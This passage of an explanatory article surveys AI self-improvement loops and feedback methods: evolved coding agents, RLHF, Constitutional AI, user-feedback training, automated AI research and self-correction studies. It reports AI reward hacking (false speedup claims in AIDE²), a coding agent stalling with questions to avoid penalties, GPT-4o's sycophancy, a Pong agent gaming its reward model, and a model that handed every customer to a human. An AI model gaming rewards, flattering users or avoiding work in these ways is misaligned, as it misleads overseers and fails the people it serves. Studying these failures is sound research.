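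The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is probably more accurate, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that did well by chance on those 50 tasks.

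Zhang and colleagues then tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the benchmark that had played no part in their evolution.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Language model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (as in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
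| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Not changed for the test | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Not changed for the test | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The new tools clearly also worked with other models and tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved on Polyglot itself. Evolving an agent on Polyglot helped much less on SWE-bench, perhaps because Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file, while fixing a SWE-bench problem may require changes to several.

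Both benchmarks score code by running tests rather than by asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept it. Even within coding, then, a higher score is only partial evidence that a system has become a better programmer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without an archive, every new agent descended from the latest working version, and one bad modification made later progress harder. When the original agent made all the modifications, scores rose early and then levelled off. That version's final SWE-bench score was 39.0%, 11 points below the full system, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese account of self-improvement research.

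### Better at tasks or better at improving

The 11-point difference bears on a central claim about self-improvement, that a system which gets better at its work also gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues assume this holds for a coding agent because modifying its own code is a coding task. They criticise STOP and similar systems for using tasks that don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement.

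Yet an agent can fix bugs well and still be poor at deciding what to change about itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, accounts for this by guiding its search by the "metaproductivity" of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good choice of parent if its descendants do well.

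The startup Weco tested the claim more directly with AIDE², which it presented in July 2026. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which works on machine-learning problems, heuristic algorithms and fast code for graphics processors. The system ran unattended for eight days and 100 rounds, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports. It rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven versions, each stronger than the last. On three benchmarks not used in the search, it outperformed a version that engineers had tuned by hand. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the hand-tuning took two years.

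Weco took precautions against misleading scores. The agents could see a public score for every task, but only a private score, hidden from them, determined which versions survived. Each evaluation also had a fixed budget, so a version couldn't win by using more computing power.

An agent can still score well on a hidden test by luck. Suppose 100 equally good agents take a test whose random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer will appear to be about 5 points better than it is, even though none of the agents has seen the answers. The results on unseen benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the private scores. The company iCompaas reports a gain of 0.053 on one of these benchmarks, MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions. If there had been no real improvement, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 400 tests.

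Cheating also became less common. Early versions often reported false speedups on graphics-processor tasks. According to iCompaas, the rate of this reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%, compared with 42% for the hand-tuned agent. The hidden score probably contributed, since a trick that raised only the public score would not have helped a version survive. But 34% is still high, and a trick that raised both scores would have gone undetected.

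Weco then used an improved version as the outer agent to test whether it was better at making improvements. It reached good results faster than the original outer agent but did not produce a better inner agent. Weco therefore claims only the second of its four levels of self-improvement, at which the system improves itself more efficiently than human engineers could. The third level requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) likewise finds no adequate public evidence that any system has reached that point.

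This seems to conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents that modified themselves ended up better. The starting agents may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very basic agent, and a better file-editing tool makes almost any later modification easier. Once an agent has good tools, further progress may depend more on choosing what to try, and the frozen language model largely determines that choice. The AIDE² result is still favourable, because an improver that reaches the same point sooner would save time and money in every later round, though the gains would not keep growing if the end point stayed the same.

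### Instructions written by people and by models

An agent can also improve by collecting written instructions instead of changing its code. Many coding agents use *skills*, documents they consult when needed that explain how to do a particular kind of work. *SkillsBench* (2026) measured the value of skills on more than 80 tasks in 11 fields, using programs to check the results. Agents attempted each task without a skill, with one written by people, and with one they had written themselves.

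Human-written documents raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, where language models have already learned most of the usual procedures. The documents made results worse on 16 tasks. Model-written documents produced no measurable gain on average.

The human-written documents contained facts and procedures that the models lacked, or at least did not reliably use. The models wrote their own documents before attempting the task, so they had no new information to add. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also wrote their own improvements, but they started from logs of their failures, and the benchmark then showed which changes worked. *SkillsBench* therefore shows that models gain little from writing their own instructions without feedback, not that they can't write useful ones.

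### When a fixed test stops being useful

The sorting loop stopped getting useful feedback once every program passed, but a fixed test can stop being useful even earlier. If an agent solves 98 of 100 tasks, no later version can score more than 2 points higher, and the random error in its score is about 1.4 points. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that a self-improving agent can only become as good as the test that scores it. That claim is a little too strong, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also improved on tasks outside their benchmark. But once the best agents all get nearly the same score, the loop cannot reliably choose between them.

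The Red Queen Gödel Machine tries to keep selection going among programs that pass the same tests by replacing its AI reviewer from time to time. When coding agents learn to satisfy one reviewer, the system looks for a stricter one, which can still give those programs different scores. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their rivals do.

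Strictness alone would be a poor goal, because the strictest reviewer rejects everything. It would have t = 0 and f = 0, so its index would be zero. The system's fixed set of labelled code changes guards against this. If half of those changes deserve acceptance, a reviewer that rejects them all gets only half right.

The system still depends on these labels and the benchmark's own tests, but the labels also limit what the reviewers can learn. If none of the labelled changes contains a particular kind of security flaw, a reviewer that can detect the flaw scores no better on them than one that can't, so someone would have to add examples of it.

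Nic Lane, one of the researchers, calls the finding "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). But Lane also sees a much cheaper route to capable agents, in which openly available models do most of the search and stronger models guide it. The team says it needs longer runs to find out how far the method can go.

The availability of tests has also influenced which fields have self-improvement loops. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 loops in 22 fields and sorted the fields by how people check work in them. Fifty-three of the loops were in fields where people usually check work against tests or exact answers, by simulation, or by reproducing a published result. The other two were in fields that rely on physical experiments or expert judgement.

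The data don't support weaker model performance as the main reason the other fields lack loops. In economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decision-making, models answer 68% to 81% of knowledge questions correctly, about as well as in many fields that have loops. Across the 17 fields with suitable data, those where work is harder to check tended to have fewer loops, even after Tan and colleagues controlled for the models' knowledge (a correlation of −0.67). The sample is small, and it covers only loops that researchers have already built, so it doesn't show where loops could work. A loop in history or law would need some other source of verdicts, most obviously experts who read the work.

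## Human review and real-world outcomes as feedback

Experts can judge work that no program can score, but they are slow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. At two minutes each, one person would need about 88 years of full-time work to review them. Researchers therefore collect far fewer human judgments and use them to train a reward model that predicts how people would judge the remaining answers.

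### From comparisons to a reward

People score attempts inconsistently, since one rater's 6 may be another's 8. They find it easier to pick the better of two attempts. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The difference between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

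P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If r(A) and r(B) are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is 50%. If r(A) is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if r(A) is higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a choice the model rated unlikely changes the weights more.

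The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

average r − βD(π‖π₀).

Here π is its current policy and π₀ is its policy before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also kept Diplodocus close to human play, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared.

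Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each pair of answers has a right choice and the contractors make independent errors, each contractor is right about 84% of the time. A reward model can average out independent errors over many comparisons, but not errors that the contractors share, such as a tendency to favor confident answers.

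As the policy changes, it produces kinds of answers that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues tested training without new comparisons in the video game Pong. With a reward model trained only on early comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. In their full method, people compared the agent's latest behaviour throughout training, so they could rank such behaviour lower. Without new comparisons, a policy's score from the reward model can keep rising while people's opinion of its answers falls.

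### Principles from people, verdicts from a model

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's judgments. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the two-stage method in 2022 to make models less harmful.

The model first answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. It then receives a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, uses it to criticise its answer and writes a revision. The researchers fine-tune the model on the revisions.

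In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Bai and colleagues collected about 183,000 of these comparisons on harmfulness and combined them with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a reward model on both sets, then trained the language model against it as before.

Human raters found the model less harmful than one trained on human comparisons of harmfulness, at a similar level of helpfulness. Human testing matters because a model that misreads a principle may repeat the mistake in thousands of comparisons, and its own verdicts would not reveal it. People still wrote the principles, judged which responses were more helpful, and checked the outcome, unlike in later methods where a model rewards itself.

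### What reviewers reject after the tests pass

People may not want to maintain a program even if it passes its tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between passing tests and being code that people want to maintain. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked for faulty tests, and recruited four active *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects.

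The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the problems. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. They were not told which changes were AI-written. METR asked them to judge each change as they normally would, but not to reject it for lacking new tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which had already passed a real review. Human verdicts are evidently noisy, although the artificial setting may have contributed to the disagreement. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that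 passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. In others, the change broke different code or did not fix the reported problem, even though every test had passed. The opposite error, a correct fix failing the tests, was rare. When maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed changes, they found one for only 1 of 27 problems.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The models are also old now. But a loop that selects agents by their SWE-bench scores, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, doesn't directly select for code that maintainers would accept.

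One remedy is to turn reviewers' standards into a reusable test. The company Cognition did this in June 2026 with FrontierCode, for which experienced maintainers wrote the criteria. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the test's hardest part, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026).

### Learning from what users do

Once a system is in use, its users' behaviour provides feedback that nobody has to commission. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

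0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before.

This method needs data from the current version of the model, because old data describe suggestions the model might no longer make. Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next training step, whereas a test suite can return results in seconds.

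User ratings are also noisy. A company would need about 25,000 ratings for each version to reliably detect a rise in satisfaction from 80% to 81%. Collecting this feedback also exposes real users to the system's mistakes.

Feedback that arrives later can be more informative. A programmer accepts a suggestion within seconds but may not discover a bug in it for months. Cursor trained its coding agent on signals that included what happened to the agent's edits. At one point the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written.

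OpenAI ran into a more serious problem with users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can reinforce agreement as well as quality.

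The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. More thumbs-up data would not have helped, because the ratings measured the wrong thing and missed what the testers had noticed.

### Finding the cause of a failure

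A bad outcome does not show what caused it. If a customer never receives a promised refund, the agent may not have requested it, or the payment tool may have failed. Penalising the agent in the second case would discourage correct behaviour.

The *CARE* loop separates failures caused by the model from those caused by something else, such as a tool or an instruction, before any training. It runs in customer service for a food-delivery business in seven regions, where an in-house model with 31 billion parameters handles some conversations and GPT-5.4 handles others. An outside model inspects the in-house model's conversations and traces each confirmed failure to its cause. Staff fix the faults that lie outside the in-house model.

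When the error is the model's own, the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision and writes a corrected version of that decision. The model then tries the decision again. A second copy of the model, which can see the diagnosis and the correction, acts as the teacher, and training moves the first copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's. As with the hints in STaR, the model learns to manage without the extra help.

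Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. An outside model drives the inspections used to select training cases and those used to calculate these percentages, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases. User satisfaction, a more independent measure, rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's level to 1.7 points above it.

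Relying on simulated customers alone would have been misleading. After its initial training on past conversations, the model completed many more simulated cases but also had more confirmed failures. The simulator's record of whether a refund went through is especially solid evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the agent tells the customer.

The training method also affects what a model learns from such feedback. A model trained on preferences between answers, using a small set of corrections, learned to hand every customer to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. With the teacher method and the same corrections, the pass rate stayed at 94.1%.

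### Running AI experiments

AI research also gets feedback from experiments, which show whether a new training method works, and from colleagues, who decide whether the result is meaningful. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how much of this work the company has handed to its Claude models.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

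In a more controlled test, Claude receives a program that trains a small model and must make the program faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task suits a self-improvement loop very well because a clock and a fixed set of checks evaluate every attempt.

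Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach after training on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that produces 70% has closed half of the gap. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

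The case that people will be needed less for running experiments is already strong, at least when someone has defined the goal. It is also getting stronger for tasks with less clearly defined goals. On the most open-ended programming work at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although a Claude model decided what counted as success.

### Judging the results

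Anthropic says people are still better than AI at deciding which results to trust. A high score alone is not enough to justify that trust. The agents that closed 97% of the gap had almost solved their problem by the agreed measure, and only a further test on full-sized models showed that the result did not carry over cleanly.

Many research results cannot be judged by a single score. Chen and colleagues observe that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. If a self-improvement loop keeps every result its agents call a success, later rounds may build on gains that do not exist. Catching such errors often requires a human reviewer who knows the subject well enough to notice what a paper leaves out.

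Relying on people for these judgements slows the loop down. Suppose writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 5 times faster. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a process. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

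Anthropic has begun to automate code review too. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds to the feedback they provide. It may add less as Claude writes more of the code, because the reviewer could miss the same kinds of errors that the writer makes.

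Still, people may also be needed less for judging. An AI reviewer can rerun an experiment, change one condition at a time and check every line of a paper's code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. Unlike a second opinion on the write-up, these checks produce new evidence.

### Measuring the speed-up

If AI is making AI research more productive, models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff.

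Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that an index combining many benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that this could soon change.

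Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers well-specified tasks, so it could miss the kind of shortcoming that the maintainers found in code. However, the public data may understate the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

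Doubling the pace of AI progress would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If better methods normally account for half to two thirds of progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double.

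Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments), so finding methods three times as fast with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration, Cotra estimates that this required 4 to 9 times the labour at first and perhaps 10 times now, because the easiest discoveries come first. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

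The square root is there because researchers have to test an idea to learn whether it works. These experiments are the external feedback of AI research, and computing power limits how many a company can run. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling so far rules out the view that this limit would block a large speed-up from the start, but that the limit could still take effect later.

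### Choosing the questions

AI still contributes least to deciding what to work on. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifying whether a line of research has succeeded from choosing what deserves evaluation in the first place. Better evaluators would help with verification, but they do not solve the problem of choosing.

Anthropic tested a small version of this skill. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

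Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where the model's would have led. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

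Anthropic gives two reasons to expect that people will matter less even in choosing research questions. The first is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas are years apart. If so, a system with mediocre research taste could still achieve a great deal. The second is that models may eventually acquire research taste, just as they eventually learned to explain jokes.

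Training a system to choose good research questions would require feedback on its choices, which is slow to arrive. A research direction may take months to succeed or fail, and nobody learns where the questions a team passed over would have led. Records of past projects could shorten the wait, since they already contain both the choices and their outcomes. But someone still has to run the experiment to find out whether a different choice would have been better.

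## Self-critique without outside evidence

A model can critique its own work in seconds, without waiting for an experiment or a human reviewer. If models could reliably find and fix their own mistakes, a self-improvement loop could run on any subject they can write about.

### Generate, criticise, revise

Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea, Self-Refine, in 2023. A single language model writes a draft, criticises it, and uses the criticism to revise it, with a separate prompt for each step. The cycle repeats until the model finds nothing more to fix or reaches a set number of rounds. The model's weights do not change.

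Suppose a model has written a sorting program that drops duplicates because it stores the numbers in a set. When the model reviews the code, it may notice that a set holds each number only once. Or it may approve the logic and suggest clearer variable names, which leaves the bug in the second draft.

CRITIC, which Zhibin Gou and colleagues introduced the same year, lets the model use a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, before it writes its criticism. If the model runs the program on [5, 5, 1], the interpreter returns [1, 5] regardless of the model's own prediction. The model still selects the input and interprets the result, so the feedback is only partly external.

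Tools don't guarantee an improvement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared several revision methods on about 100 sampled questions per test. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Reflexion lowered the average score by 19 points without tools and raised it by 3 with them. CRITIC raised the score on CommonsenseQA by 2 points but lowered it on GSM8K by 9. Self-Refine raised the GSM8K score from 86.5% to 91.7%, but models that reasoned step by step without revising reached 92.0%.

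### How the answer key had helped

Early studies reported that self-correction improved models' answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains had depended on the answer key. In the paper's own tests, a model answered each question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, a program checked each answer against the key and stopped the process once an answer was correct.

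| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

When the answer key is used to decide when to stop, the model cannot change a correct answer to a wrong one, and each extra round gives it another try at a wrong answer. Even random guessing would then look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of the errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as the model reached by reviewing its own answers.

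Without the answer key, the models could not identify which answers needed changing. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K, probably because the wrong options are also related to the question, so a request to review the answer makes the model more likely to switch to one of them.

Self-Refine's results had a different weakness, because in one test the prompt for criticism explained the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. The test asks for a text that includes a long list of given words. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

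Revision uses several responses per question, so a fair comparison must give the other method the same number. Huang and colleagues had three copies of a model debate their answers. The debate used nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### When a second look pays

These models are now old, and newer ones sometimes gain from a second look. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why results differ. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

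(1 − a)r − ah,

so revision helps only if a is below r/(r + h).

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for self-review to correct more answers than it spoils. GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of GSM8K problems correctly. Even if reviewing its answers had corrected half of its errors, making 2.4% of its correct answers wrong would have cancelled the gain.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, including several reasoning models from 2025. Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 settings on GSM8K and in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 correct ones, leaving its accuracy at about 92%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions corrected 130 answers and spoiled 44, raising its accuracy from 80% to 86%.

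Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, but its first score is suspiciously low. Meta reported about 84% for the same model when it reasoned step by step. The second pass may mostly have added reasoning that the first lacked, much as Self-Refine's second prompt added missing instructions. Phi's result has a similar problem because a length limit cut off about half of its first attempts.

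Reasoning models also review their work before they give a final answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located each candidate answer in a model's reasoning and compared it with the next one. Over 90% of the reviews in between confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

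Checking may still help these models, because the count leaves out any mistake a model catches before it reaches its first answer. Two models trained on examples with more reviewing also scored about 4 points higher than models trained on examples with little reviewing, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers.

Finding a mistake and fixing it are separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model identified only 15 of its 148 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems as wrong, but corrected 43 of the 148 when it had to try again without a hint. A second attempt can therefore succeed even if the model has not identified an error in the first.

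### Ten rounds of rewriting

More rounds of review might help if one does little. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small commercial models revise their answers ten times. The 144 runs covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. The models worked unaided in half the runs and received one outside check, such as a calculation or a verified fact, in round three of the others.

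DeVilling's main measure was *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. It is 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with almost nothing in common. In the unaided runs, the average distance fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In the runs with a check, it rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

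Edit distance measures change in wording, which can be unrelated to accuracy. Changing "The answer is 12" to "The answer is 17" replaces one character in 16, for a distance of about 0.06, but may turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Rewriting the sentence as "We therefore get 12" changes most of the characters but keeps the same answer. Edit distance would also be expected to fall when a model has found the right answer and stopped editing.

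Accuracy is therefore the more important result. It stayed flat or fell slightly on arithmetic and code in the unaided runs, so the models were settling on wrong answers as well as right ones. DeVilling gives no accuracy for the runs with a check, so the study doesn't establish that the check improved the answers. The instructions may also have exaggerated the contrast, because they told the models not to add new information except at the check. Any new sentence, even an irrelevant one, might have made the wording change again.

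### A failing test or just another try

Medical trials deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) applied the idea to code repair, using 290 cases in which a small model, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, had failed a Python problem eight times. The model then got four more attempts under each of five conditions. A program counted as a success only if it also passed tests that never appeared in the prompt.

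| What the model saw along with the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice (the placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

Seeing the failed program made the models much less likely to succeed. Adding the failed tests made up for this, while generic advice in the same format barely helped, so the models were using the information in the tests. But no condition did better than starting afresh. In a separate sample of 60 cases, generic advice also did better than the failed tests, so the advantage of the tests may not be robust.

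Chen and colleagues conclude that feedback helps because a failing test is a counterexample, not because the model is given the problem again. That is fair, but for designing a loop, it matters just as much that repair with feedback tied with fresh attempts. The tests were essential in every condition because they determined which attempts counted as solutions. For these models, tests were at least as useful for selecting among new programs as for explaining what was wrong with an old one.

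In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that explaining the error mattered even less. A model with 1.5 billion weights solved 56.6% of 378 Python problems on its first attempt. With up to eight retries, it solved 68.8%, whether it received full test results or only a notice that its program was wrong. It solved 74.9% when it started afresh each time, so the 12-point gain over the first attempt doesn't show that feedback helped.

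Models that saw a failed program tended to copy it. Across three model sizes, 33% to 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7 billion weights the methods were statistically tied. Much stronger models may therefore have no disadvantage, but that alone would not mean the test results help them.

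Starting again also wastes little work when the task is to write one short function, but it wastes more when an agent has spent hours on a large codebase. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) examined 181 failed attempts at real Python bugs. Every way of reminding the agent of its failure slightly raised the success rate of the next attempt, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

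The success of self-repair depends heavily on what the feedback contains. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested how well models repair programs that control robots. Repair based on the model's own reflections succeeded in 25% of failed cases, compared with about 70% for fresh attempts and 90% for concise feedback suited to the task. The reflection method also changed how much of the old code the model saw, so the reflections themselves may not be the cause of the lower success rate.

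### Where trained checkers get their standards

Self-checking has worked best in advanced mathematics. International Mathematical Olympiad problems require full proofs, which an answer key can't score. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline in which a commercial model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a proof, lists the proof's errors and gaps, and then revises it. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes several checks in a row. It solved five of that year's six problems.

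Huang and Yang did not train the model, and their pipeline ran without an answer key or human grades. The model's ability to check proofs still had outside sources, since the companies behind such models train them on human judgements and problems with checkable answers, among other things. Huang and Yang also wrote the checker's instructions, and people had to confirm that the finished proofs were correct.

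DeepSeekMath-V2, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek released later that year, has a verifier trained specifically for proofs. Experts graded a set of proofs, and the verifier learned to predict their grades. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof a low grade while citing an error that isn't there, so experts also graded its criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge criticisms as the experts did.

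The verifier's scores then became the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. In later rounds, many runs of the verifier replaced the experts in grading new proofs. The finished system can check and revise a proof without human grades, but it learned its standard from them.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, wanted to train a checker without human grades. They noticed that a model often misses the flaw in its own solution but can find it when it also sees a correct one, because it then only has to compare the two. So, as in the *CARE* loop, they had a better-informed copy of the model teach another:

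1. The teacher sees a problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution. It writes a verdict and a criticism.
2. The student sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to imitate the teacher.
3. The student also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the answer key.

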